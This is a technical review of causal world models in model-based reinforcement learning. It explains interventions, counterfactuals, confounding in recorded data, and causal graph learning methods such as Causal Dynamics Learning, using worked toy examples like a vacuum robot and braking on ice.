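# Causal world models in model-based reinforcement learning: planning, counterfactual explanation and plausibility checks

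## What is a world model, and what would make it causal?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually given the action an agent takes in it. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm or a program playing a video game. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions there first. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *World Models* that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the idea in machine learning in 2018 by showing that an agent could train entirely inside a simulation generated by its own learned model. Learning to act for reward with the help of such a model is called model-based reinforcement learning.

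Researchers disagree about what the term "world model" covers. Zidan and colleagues contrast a narrow definition (a learned rule for what follows each action, plus a predictor of reward) with a broad one, in which a world model is a general-purpose simulator that also supports causal inference. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. The team adds that a useful model must predict how the environment changes under intervention, which requires more than knowing which observations tend to occur together.

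### States, actions and imagined rollouts

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) illustrates its method with the vacuum world, a textbook environment in which a robot vacuum cleaner (the agent) moves between two adjacent cells. The state describes everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. Here it has three variables: position (1 or 2), clean1 and clean2 (each yes or no), which makes eight possible states. The actions are Left, Right and Suck. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number set by the designer, such as one point per clean cell. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, for instance "Suck if this cell is dirty, otherwise move to the other one". A good policy earns a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting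 for less.

The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the textbook version, Suck always works. If a worn motor makes suction fail one time in five and the robot is standing on dirt in cell 1, the transition model gives Suck a 0.8 probability of cleaning the cell and a 0.2 probability of leaving it dirty. Such a setting is a Markov decision process when the current state and action contain all the information that helps predict the next state.

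Real agents get camera images instead of three variables, and they have to learn the transition model from experience. The best-known example is Dreamer, a family of agents from Google DeepMind. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version. Its world model compresses the agent's observations into a latent state, an internal description of the situation, and learns to predict the next latent state and the reward from the action. A second network, the actor, is the policy, and a third, the critic, estimates the return. The actor trains entirely on rollouts, in which the world model starts from a situation in the agent's past experience and predicts the consequences of the actor's choices for 16 steps. Actions become more likely if their return exceeds the critic's estimate. The rollouts are used only in training,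 so in the real environment the actor picks actions without lookahead. With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. Newer agents such as *R2-Dreamer* (2026) keep the actor–critic scheme unchanged. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns from fixed recordings alone. It obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task of over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without interacting with the game during training.

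With this recipe, if the world model predicts a reward for the wrong action, nothing inside the rollout can correct the mistake, and the actor will learn to take that action. So it matters a lot whether the model has learned what actions cause or only what tends to accompany them in the data.

### The vacuum world as a structural causal model

The structural causal model is the standard tool for stating that difference. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts: a set U of background variables, whose values come from factors outside the model; a set V of variables that the model explains; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The background variables act as noise, and fixing their values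 determines the value of every variable in V.

For one step of the vacuum world with its worn motor, let u be a noise variable that equals 1 with probability 0.8. A prime marks the value at the next step. The functions are:

- action = Suck if the current cell is dirty, otherwise a move to the other cell
- position′ = 1 after Left, 2 after Right, unchanged after Suck
- clean1′ = yes if clean1 is already yes, or if action = Suck, position = 1 and u = 1; otherwise no
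- clean2′ = the same with clean2 in place of clean1 and position = 2

Each line is an assignment that runs only from causes to effect. The causal graph omits the arithmetic and has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. There are arrows to clean1′ from clean1, position and action. Leaving out an arrow from clean2 makes a claim about the world, which is that changing the dirt in cell 2 will not change cell 1 on the next step.

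An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces that variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. Under do(action = Suck), the constant replaces the policy's function, so the robot sucks whatever the state of the floor. Under do(clean1 = no), cell 1 is dirty, as if somebody had emptied a dustpan onto it.

Seeing an action can support different conclusions from setting it. Someone who knows the robot's policy and sees the robot suck can infer that the cell was dirty. If they instead make it suck by pressing a button on a remote control, they can't infer this, because the action no longer depends on the dirt.

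### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, written P(y | x), concerns what one observation reveals about another, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if someone acts, such as what sales would follow if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. A counterfactual, written P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns a particular case that has already happened. It is the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

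The levels can support conflicting decisions about the same system. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinic in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it when they see high blood pressure, which in this clinic only resistant patients have. Among treated patients 74 percent survive, against 32 percent of the untreated, which makes the drug look effective. But if everyone received it, only 25 percent would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did. At the counterfactual level, the drug would have saved about 2 percent of the patients who went untreated and died, and killed roughly 90 percent of those who went untreated and lived. The drug is therefore bad on average, but the doctors were prescribing it well. The clinic's records of treatment and survival would not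 be enough to show either fact. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can show both, because it can also answer questions about interventions and observations, which is why Pearl put counterfactuals at the top.

Someone who has the full structural causal model can calculate all of these numbers, but a learner has only data. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, limits what the learner can infer from that data. A higher level of the hierarchy collapses to a lower one when every model that matches the truth on the lower level must also match it on the higher. According to the theorem, if one drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing one with a collapse would be zero. There will therefore typically be some causal question that data from the lower levels cannot settle, even with more data of the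 same kind, more computation or a larger network.

The theorem applies only to what data can show without assumptions. A researcher who can defend part of the causal graph may well be able to work out an intervention's effect from passive observations, and most causal inference does this. Also, "almost never" leaves room for exceptions that engineers run into quite often. There are none in the step from association to intervention, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows, but knowing the effects of interventions is enough to answer counterfactual questions when the system is fully deterministic. In the textbook vacuum world, where suction never fails, anyone who knows the state and the effect of every action also knows what any other action would have done. With the worn motor, that knowledge is no longer enough.

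Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the level of intervention, because an agent that chooses its own actions is constantly running experiments. This is correct, but those experiments vary only the agent's actions. The agent never removes a part of the environment to learn what that part does.

### Three claims under one name

Researchers who call a world model causal may be making any of three claims, and the evidence needed for each is different.

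In the most modest sense, a world model is causal if it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's own actions: for every state and every available action, its prediction equals P(s′ | s, do(a)). Fitting the data well does not guarantee this, because a network trained on logs learns the association, P(s′ | s, a). In *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, Kori and Russo (2026) give the conditions under which the two are equal. The logs must contain the relevant actions in the relevant states, and either the actions must have been random or no unrecorded factor can have influenced both action and outcome (confounding). Otherwise, in their words, the transition model is "only a predictive conditional". An agent that gathers its own experience, as DreamerV3 does, avoids confounding because its actions depend only on what it has recorded and on random sampling, but recordings of someone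 else's behaviour may be confounded.

A stronger claim is that the model also predicts correctly when something other than the agent changes a state variable. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a warning lamp that lights whenever cell 1 is dirty. One learned model computes the next state of cell 1 from the dirt, and another computes it from the lamp. Lamp and dirt agree in every state that the robot's own actions can produce, so both models make identical, correct predictions for Left, Right and Suck. If somebody then removes the bulb, the model that relies on the lamp predicts a clean floor where there is dirt. If somebody instead tips dirt onto cell 1, a correct model must also predict that the lamp turns on, so it must represent dirt as the cause of the light and not the reverse.

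The argument depends on the lamp. In the original three-variable world, all eight states occur in ordinary operation, so a model that is right about actions in all eight is also right about what follows a spilled dustpan. A model can be right about actions but wrong about such outside changes when some variables move together throughout training, as many do in camera images. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) therefore predicts that predictive models built as one undivided network will handle substituted actions of a kind they met in training, but degrade sharply when someone intervenes on new objects or when effects are delayed. It predicts that models representing objects or causes separately will degrade more gracefully. According to the paper, this forecast would be undercut if undivided models did equally well on unfamiliar interventions with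 the same computing budget.

The strongest claim is that the model can determine what would have happened in a particular past case if the robot had acted differently. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two brushes, A and B, each of which lifts the dirt half the time. In one version, both brushes need current from a battery that randomly fails on half the steps. In another, the current always flows, but goes to one brush or the other at random on each step. No experiment on outcomes can distinguish the two machines, because each brush succeeds in half of all trials on both. But if the robot tries brush A and the dirt stays put, brush B would also have failed on the first machine, whereas it would have lifted the dirt on the second. Trying brush B a moment later doesn't show which is true, because the current is randomly determined again on each step.

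Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove the general point with two equally small models. Let U be a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. In the first model, both actions lead to the outcome U; in the second, one action leads to U and the other to −U. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both models, but for the same U, switching from the first action to the second changes nothing in the first model and shifts the outcome by −2U in the second. *Look Back* (2026) notes that any Markov decision process can be rewritten as deterministic functions plus noise, that is, as a structural causal model. There are usually many ways to do this, however, and the transition probabilities do not determine which is right. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes the gap as one between averages and individuals, since an ordinary world model estimates an action's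 average effect before the action is taken, whereas a question about a surprising outcome concerns that one case.

An agent does not need the strongest claim to choose the action with the highest expected reward. Yang and colleagues show that the separate predictions for each action determine the expected advantage of switching. Those predictions do not determine how often a switch does harm. With the two brushes, the average gain from switching is zero on both machines, but a switch turns success into failure half the time on the machine with the wandering current and never on the other. Working out how often a switch does harm, or whether a given failure was the agent's fault, requires counterfactuals.

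The claims form a ladder only if the counterfactuals extend to changes in any variable, which in practice they may not. *Look Back* defines a counterfactual world model as one that takes an observed transition and predicts how it would have gone under another action. It compares this model to an editing model, and an ordinary world model to a generative one. Such a model could be right about every alternative action and still be wrong about the lamp. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (2026) gives the most demanding definition of a causal world model, as a learned approximation of the whole structural causal model, including the noise distribution. Given the hierarchy theorem, a system cannot meet that definition just by fitting transitions, however closely.

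### "Causal" as in "forward in time"

Many papers use "causal" in a different sense. In the design of neural networks for sequences, a causal model is one that computes each element from earlier elements only. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses the word this way. Its robot system, LingBot-VA, generates video and actions in short chunks, and a mask prevents later chunks from influencing earlier ones, on the grounds that in the physical world "the present state depends only on the past". The system predicts the coming frames from past frames and actions, then infers which action would produce those frames. This may be a sensible way to control a robot, but it is different from computing the effect of a proposed action. The mask also doesn't separate causes from things that merely occur alongside them, so a network restricted to past inputs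 can still base its predictions on those correlations.

"Counterfactual" has a loose usage too: some work on visual perception uses "counterfactual world modeling" for filling in masked parts of an image. Occasionally one paper uses both senses of "causal". Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer 4's video compressor "causal in time", meaning that it never uses later frames. To avoid "causal confusion", they also block the description of the current task from reaching the world model's predictions, so that the agent's goal can affect the predicted future only through its actions.

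## When does a model trained on past behaviour predict the effects of new actions?

A planner needs P(s′ | s, do(a)), but a model fitted to recordings learns P(s′ | s, a). For the two to be equal, Kori and Russo require consistency, full coverage of the relevant actions, and no confounding. Consistency means that an action carried out on command is the same as the action recorded under that name. A recorded "hard brake" that usually came with a steering correction would violate this.

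*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) uses toy environments to show that coverage and the absence of confounding are both necessary. If a demonstrator always takes action 0 and gets outcome 0, the recordings would be the same whether action 1 led to outcome 0 or outcome 1. Now suppose the demonstrator sees a coin that the learner can't see, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the outcome matches the action. In another, the outcome depends only on the coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Both environments produce recordings in which action and outcome always match and both actions are common. But an agent that takes action 1 regardless of the coin gets outcome 1 every time in the first environment and only half the time in the second.

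### Actions missing from the recordings

A neural network will produce a prediction for an action it has never seen in a given state, but the recordings can't be used to check that prediction. Recordings of experts leave out many actions because experts behave consistently. *AnyGoal* (2026) took world models trained on expert behaviour, substituted other actions into recorded states and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The predictions changed less in states where the expert mostly acted one way, such as while carrying a peg towards its target. A small change is not necessarily an error, since some actions make little difference, but a model whose predictions barely depend on the action is of little use for choosing one.

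Random actions in the training data can teach a model the effects of actions that are missing from past behaviour. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) varied the probability of a random action in its training data from 1 to 99 percent, and in two environments more randomness gave better one-step predictions. Nobody can collect data this way on public roads, and recordings of driving there contain very few collisions. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) found that driving models therefore learn what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases that ended well, so they predict safe outcomes for dangerous manoeuvres.

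### A driver who can see the ice

A hidden common cause of actions and outcomes biases the model's predictions even when every action appears often in the data. Suppose a self-driving car learns from recordings of a human driver on a road that is icy half the time. The driver can tell when there is ice, but the car's sensors can't, so the model's state leaves it out. The driver brakes hard with probability 0.9 when the road is dry and 0.1 when it is icy, and otherwise brakes gently. Hard braking causes a skid 5 percent of the time on a dry road and 80 percent on ice. Gentle braking never causes a skid on a dry road but causes one 30 percent of the time on ice.

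A driving log might record 2,000 stops, half on a dry road and half on ice. The driver brakes hard 900 times on the dry road, with 45 skids, and 100 times on ice, with 80 skids. That makes 125 skids in 1,000 hard stops, or 12.5 percent. If the driver braked hard at all 2,000 stops, the car would skid 50 times on the dry road and 800 times on ice, or at 42.5 percent of stops.

| Braking | Skids in the recordings | Skids if the car always brakes this way |
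|---|---|---|
| Hard | 12.5% | 42.5% |
| Gentle | 27% | 15% |

Hard braking is almost three times as risky as gentle braking, but in the recordings it looks less than half as risky. Both columns are averages of the same skid rates for dry and icy roads, but with different weights. For hard braking, the weight on ice in the recordings is P(ice | hard braking), which is 0.1 because the driver avoided braking hard on ice. When the action is forced, the weight is P(ice), which is 0.5.

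More recordings would only bring the estimate closer to 12.5 percent. Testing the model on held-out recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose the problem, since 12.5 percent is the correct prediction for that driver. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes the same point about world models in general: a model can fit the logs while attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error will not reveal the mistake. The error appears once the car selects its own actions, and a safety check that relied on the same model would approve the hard braking.

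If the car had learned from its own stops, it would have found the right answer. It can't see the ice, so ice would have been equally common whichever way it braked. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, prove that in this case the ordinary conditional probability equals the interventional one, whatever policy collected the data, as long as that policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation. Recordings of somebody else are just as good if that person knew nothing the learner doesn't. For example, a human playing an Atari game sees and hears only the game's output.

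Most human demonstrators know more than the recordings show. Gasse and colleagues imagine drivers who brake when they see a pedestrian about to cross, before the pedestrian enters the car camera's narrower view. In the recordings, braking is followed by a person appearing in front of the car. A robot trained on them to avoid hitting people might learn never to brake. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same risk in software agents built from several language-model modules, where hidden factors can affect both a module's action and later outcomes.

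### When the model sees less than the policy

An agent's own experience can also be confounded if its model gets less information than its policy had. In *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) studied partial models, which leave out some of the observations. A partial model might predict the final reward directly from the starting state and a list of actions. This saves a lot of computation because the model doesn't have to generate an image for each intermediate step. The game-playing system MuZero plans with a model of this kind. But the policy saw the omitted observations and acted on them, so they are confounders for the model.

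In one example, an agent that visits a forest meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5 and running away gives 0. The plan "visit, then hug" is worth 0.25 on average. But an experienced agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, so a partial model trained on its experience predicts a reward close to 1 for that plan. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Even perfect behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home, but a planner using the partial model goes to the forest.

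Correcting the prediction to 0.25 would not be enough for good planning, because that figure applies to an agent that commits to hugging before it has seen the bear. Rezende and colleagues give the model one small extra input from inside the agent, such as the action the agent intended before random exploration could replace it. The model predicts the intention, then predicts the outcome from the intention and the action taken. If the agent intends to hug only teddies, the intention is enough to identify the bear. Once the intention is known, only the exploration randomness determines the action, so the bear no longer confounds the relationship between action and outcome. The planner can now evaluate "hug if I would intend to hug, otherwise run", which is worth 0.5, and choose to stay at home. This works only if exploration sometimes produces every action after every intention.

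Across 500 randomly generated policies in the forest without the home option, the uncorrected model was more over-optimistic when a better policy had collected its data, so it would get worse as the agent improved. The correction also helped models trained by gradient descent, raising the rewards from planning in a small Pac-Man game. In a 3D maze with food randomly on the left or the right, the corrected model's rollouts contained food about half the time, as they should, while the uncorrected model's contained it too often. Dreamer gets the same protection but needs more computation, because its rollouts generate the full latent state on which the actor bases each action. Neither method protects against changes in the environment itself, and the proof covers only changes in the policy.

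### Self-delusion in sequence models

Some models predict actions and observations in one sequence, as a language model predicts the next word regardless of who wrote the last one. If such a model also chooses the actions, it can mistake its own choices for evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. Then the model plays without being told, picks box 1 at random, and computes the chance of a prize given that choice. In its training data box 1 was opened only when the prize was inside, so it predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, which the model would get by treating its choice as an intervention, do(box 1), and so not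 as evidence of where the prize is.

The mistake compounds when the model makes a series of choices. The same researchers built a game with five slot-machine arms, one of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies those odds by six, so after the loss they have doubled. In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds, the imitator got stuck on a wrong arm. When it treated its past actions as interventions, it had found the best arm by the end of all three runs.

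Ortega and colleagues suggest that this may be why a chatbot that has guessed wrongly keeps repeating the guess. They expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. They also distinguish it from confounding in recorded data, although Gasse, Grasset and colleagues call such confounding "the delusion problem" in *Using Confounded Data in Offline RL*. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but a self-deluding model may predict the expert perfectly and go wrong only when it acts in the expert's place.

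*Shaking the foundations* proposes fixing this by having the model take its own actions during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done at each point. This requires an expert to be available during training, and the paper leaves open how to learn from recordings alone. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, showed that retraining the model on the results of its own actions also works. They trained a small network on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but its last five digits changed from game to game, so the network could only guess them. At first it expected its guesses to open the lock. After retraining on its own games, with the failures labelled, a measure of its delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy barely changed, from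 16 to 17 percent, because it had learned that its guesses could be wrong but had not learned the code.

### What can be done with confounded recordings

When a confounder is missing from the data, the effect of an action is generally not identifiable. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that a learner then needs further assumptions or information.

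The most direct solution is to record what the demonstrator saw. If u is the missing information, then

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(u | s) P(s′ | s, u, a).

With an ice sensor on the recorded car, this gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.425, the correct skid rate for hard braking. The calculation is possible only because the driver sometimes braked hard on ice; otherwise P(skid | ice, hard braking) would be unknown. The recordings must also include enough variables to block every route by which a hidden factor could link action and outcome, and these variables must not be consequences of the action. Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) describe this as the back-door criterion in *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*. Adding the sound of the tyres to u would break the criterion, because braking helps to cause the sound. Recording an agent's intended action is another use of the criterion, and it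 is easy because engineers can read the intention from the agent's program, which they can't do with a human driver.

If the agent can run some trials of its own, it can combine them with the recordings. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2023), in *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that pooling the two as if they were the same kind of data made the agent learn more slowly from its trials. Their method instead fits a single model with a hidden variable to both datasets. The hidden variable affects outcomes in the same way in both, but it can influence the choice of action only in the recordings. To predict the effect of the agent's own actions, the model averages over the hidden variable.

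The recordings help by limiting the results that the trials can plausibly give. In the braking example, the driver braked hard at half of all stops and skidded at 12.5 percent of those, which is 6.25 percent of all stops. Hard braking could have caused a skid at none of the other stops or at all of them, so the true skid rate for braking hard at every stop lies between 6.25 and 56.25 percent. That range is wide enough to include both the misleading 12.5 percent and the correct 42.5 percent.

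Recordings of past behaviour can still limit how often an action could work, and these limits can correct an agent misled by a few unlucky trials. In an example from Gasse and colleagues, a light is red 60 percent of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens a door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The demonstrator can see the colour, but the agent can't. The demonstrator presses A at 90 percent of red lights and 40 percent of green ones, and otherwise presses B. In the recordings, A opens the door 77 percent of the times it is pressed and B 80 percent, so B looks better. The agent then tries each button ten times, and by chance each opens the door five times. But the demonstrator pressed A and opened the door in 54 percent of all recordings, so A must work at least that often. The agent therefore raises its estimate for A and correctly chooses it.

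The method assumes that both datasets come from the same environment, that the learner knows which is which, and that the hidden variable can take enough values to represent the true state. The guarantee also requires unlimited recordings and a successful fit, which is hard to achieve with hidden variables. With 512 recorded samples, the method needed fewer trials than learning from trials alone, but only on two toy problems.

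When trials are impossible, the remaining option is to find proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the confounder. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even noisy proxies helped in toy problems, and helped more when the confounding was stronger. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses an agent's past and present observations as proxies. Its example is a clinic where doctors know whether a patient is frail but don't record it. A patient who keeps getting worse on a treatment that helps most people is probably frail, so the history contains some of the missing information. This requires the hidden factor to persist, as frailty does, because past observations would contain no information about a factor that was drawn afresh at every step.

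The method corrects only the predicted reward. The transition model still weights each hidden condition by how often it accompanied the action in the recordings. In the braking example, the model would still predict a 12.5 percent chance of skidding if skidding were part of the next state. In a simulated clinic, the corrected model led to a policy whose return was about 1.4 percent higher than the naive model's, and the corrected model's rollouts were more accurate from the second step on. The proof relies on inverting a matrix that relates observations to full states, which is possible only if the matrix is square. The simulated clinic has four observable health states but eight full states, because each patient may be at high or low risk, so the proof does not strictly apply to it.

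## How is a causal graph learned when the state variables are known?

A model can correctly predict the effects of an agent's own actions and still rely on the warning lamp where it should rely on the dirt. To avoid this, it needs the right causal graph. Most methods for learning such graphs start from a state already split into named variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints or the position of a cube on a table. Because causes come before their effects, every arrow runs from the current state or action to the next state, and the learner only has to find which arrows exist.

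### One test for each arrow

The standard method tests every pair of a current variable i and a next-step variable j. It draws an arrow from i to j if knowing i improves the prediction of j when the action and all the other current variables are already known. In the vacuum world, even if the two cells tend to be dirty at the same time, the state of cell 2 doesn't improve the prediction of cell 1's next state once the current state of cell 1, the robot's position and its action are known. The graph therefore has no arrow from clean2 to clean1′.

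Statisticians call this a conditional independence test. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, proved that under certain assumptions a single test is enough for each arrow. They measure the dependence with conditional mutual information (CMI):

CMI = E[ log P(s′ⱼ | s, a) − log P(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

Conditional mutual information (CMI) compares a predictor given the whole state with one given everything except variable i, and averages the difference in log probability over the data. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has its worn motor and the data contain all eight states and all three actions equally often. When cell 1 is dirty and the robot sucks, the full predictor gives cell 1 a 0.8 chance of becoming clean if the robot is there and no chance if it isn't. A predictor without the robot's position has to use 0.4 in both cases.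 The difference in log probability averages 0.42 over these steps, which make up a sixth of the data. The two predictors give the same probabilities everywhere else, so the CMI of position is 0.07. The CMI of clean2 is zero. But estimates from limited data are never exactly zero, so the learner draws an arrow only when the estimate is above a threshold, such as 0.01.

### When the test gets the graph wrong

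A hidden common cause can produce a false arrow. Suppose a child the robot can't detect walks through the rooms with a biscuit, dropping crumbs in cell 1 and, a step later, in cell 2. Dirt in cell 1 then helps to predict dirt in cell 2, even given everything else the robot records, so the test adds an arrow from the first to the second. A robot that relied on this arrow might rush to clean cell 1 to protect cell 2.

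Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict the next state. The child violates this assumption because older observations would help too. If cell 1 was already dirty a step earlier, its dirt now is only weak evidence that a child has just passed. Their proof shows that, as long as each variable affects its own next value, any hidden cause that could create a false arrow between state variables would also make older states useful for prediction. If older observations improve a model's predictions, something is missing from its state. The proof also assumes that the action has no causes, so it doesn't cover recordings of a driver who could see the ice.

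Effects that happen within a single time step cause a different error. If a robot opens a door that switches on a light, and the sensors record only the state before and after both events, the test will draw an arrow directly from the action to the light and none from the door to the light. Slow sensors make this error more likely. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) explains that recording a process at intervals longer than its real steps creates apparent direct links between variables at the same moment.

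The test can also miss real arrows if the data don't vary enough. The warning lamp always matches the dirt in cell 1, so neither variable improves a prediction that already uses the other. Both get a CMI of zero, and the graph has no arrow from either. The same happens to the action if the robot always follows its policy, because the state then determines the action. These cases violate faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. The test can also miss arrows when events are rare, even if no variable is redundant. If cell 1 were dirty on one step in a hundred instead of half the time, the CMI of the robot's position would fall from 0.07 to about 0.001, and a threshold of 0.01 would remove a real arrow.

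In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) measured how broken assumptions affect ten methods for finding causal graphs in time series. They ran the methods about 30 million times in total on synthetic data that violated 33 assumptions to varying degrees. All ten can find the arrows from past to present under ideal conditions. Averaged over the violations, PCMCI, which uses conditional independence tests, had an error score of 0.60, slightly worse than the 0.58 from looking at which variables were correlated. The best single method, a linear model called VarLiNGAM, scored 0.41. The ranking may not carry over to world models, because these systems had five or seven variables and no agent, and PCMCI uses a more elaborate series of tests than one per arrow. The result for missing history is still a useful warning. VarLiNGAM's error rose to 0.78 when it didn't look back far enough to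 include all the true causes, while looking back too far did very little harm.

### Causal Dynamics Learning

In 2022, most learned dynamics models were dense, meaning they predicted every next-step variable from the action and the entire current state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model predicts door A's movement partly from door B and the time of day, so its prediction can go wrong when the clock shows a time that wasn't in the training data. Their alternative, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), uses the test to remove such inputs.

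CDL trains one network per next-step variable, whereas a naive implementation would need a separate predictor for each pair of variables. Each network converts the action and each current variable into separate lists of numbers, takes the largest number at each position across the lists, and makes its prediction from the result. To hide a variable, CDL replaces every number in its list with minus infinity, which can never be the largest. Each network learns to predict from all the inputs, from all but one chosen at random, and from only the causes that CDL has identified so far. CDL calculates the CMI by comparing a network's predictions with and without a variable. The finished world model consists of the networks restricted to the identified causes.

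The graph also shows which variables a planner can ignore. CDL keeps the variables that the action can change, directly or indirectly, such as the doors. It also keeps those that the action can't change but that influence the ones it can, such as an obstacle in front of a door. It drops the rest, including the clock. This simplified state, called a state abstraction, doesn't depend on a particular reward, so the robot can reuse it for many tasks, but not for those that involve a dropped variable, such as opening door A at one o'clock. The abstraction can still be larger than necessary. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it keeps everything the agent can control, although many tasks involve only one or two of those variables.

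Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two main simulations. The first, the chemical environment, has ten coloured objects. The action recolours one of them, and the change spreads to others along a hidden graph. CDL correctly classified between 99 and 100 percent of possible arrows as present or absent. In the second, a robot arm shares a table with a cube it can move, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three drifting markers that it can't touch. CDL classified 90 percent of possible arrows correctly there, but found only 61 percent of the real ones. Accuracy was still high because most possible arrows don't exist. Of the arrows CDL drew, 98 percent were correct. It mostly missed the influence of the fixed and drifting cubes on the arm, because the arm rarely bumped into them.

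Knowing the true graph improved even these figures. After training, the researchers tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that best matched the true graph, which is impossible when the graph is unknown. The chemical environment also breaks the rule against effects within a time step, because colour changes spread along the whole chain before the next observation. When each object has a single parent, the graph treated as correct therefore has no arrows between the colours of different objects, only arrows from the action to each colour.

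The team also trained an agent to collect data for CDL. The agent was rewarded for finding transitions that the full predictor predicted more accurately than the causal one, because such a gap suggests that the graph is missing an arrow. This produced slightly more accurate graphs than random behaviour did (90.2 percent against 89.1). An agent rewarded only for prediction errors did no better than random, because it mostly moved the movable cube, which is hard to predict, and neglected the other cubes.

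For the main result, the researchers moved the chemical objects or the table markers to positions that never occurred in training, then measured predictions of other variables, which the move shouldn't have affected. All the models did about equally well on ordinary states, but the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90 percent on these altered states in some of the more complex settings, whereas CDL's hardly changed. In one of three runs on the robot arm, however, CDL had wrongly drawn an arrow from a marker, and its predictions also got somewhat worse.

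This is good evidence that the graph makes a model robust to changes in irrelevant variables, but the ones in the main chemical test were extreme. Positions that had stayed within a few hundredths of zero during training came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000 in the test. When the researchers reduced this to 100, a dense graph neural network did about as well as CDL in the version of the environment with the simplest graph. The test also changed only irrelevant variables, so it couldn't show whether the model predicts correctly after an intervention on a real cause. In a third environment, a small grid where objects push and block one another, every variable affects every other. CDL correctly learned the complete graph there, so it had no advantage over a dense model.

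### Sharing arrows between similar objects

With n variables there are about n² possible arrows, and each test takes longer when there are more variables to hold fixed, so the total computation time grows roughly as n³. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, reduce this time by sorting objects into classes. In the strategy game StarCraft, where marines fight aliens called zerglings, a single test can decide whether the position of any zergling affects the health of any marine, and all the marines share one predictor for their health. The user has to supply the classes, and objects of a class must be interchangeable, so that swapping two zerglings would not change what happens to a marine. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the number of tests manageable by applying CMI to pairs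 of whole objects.

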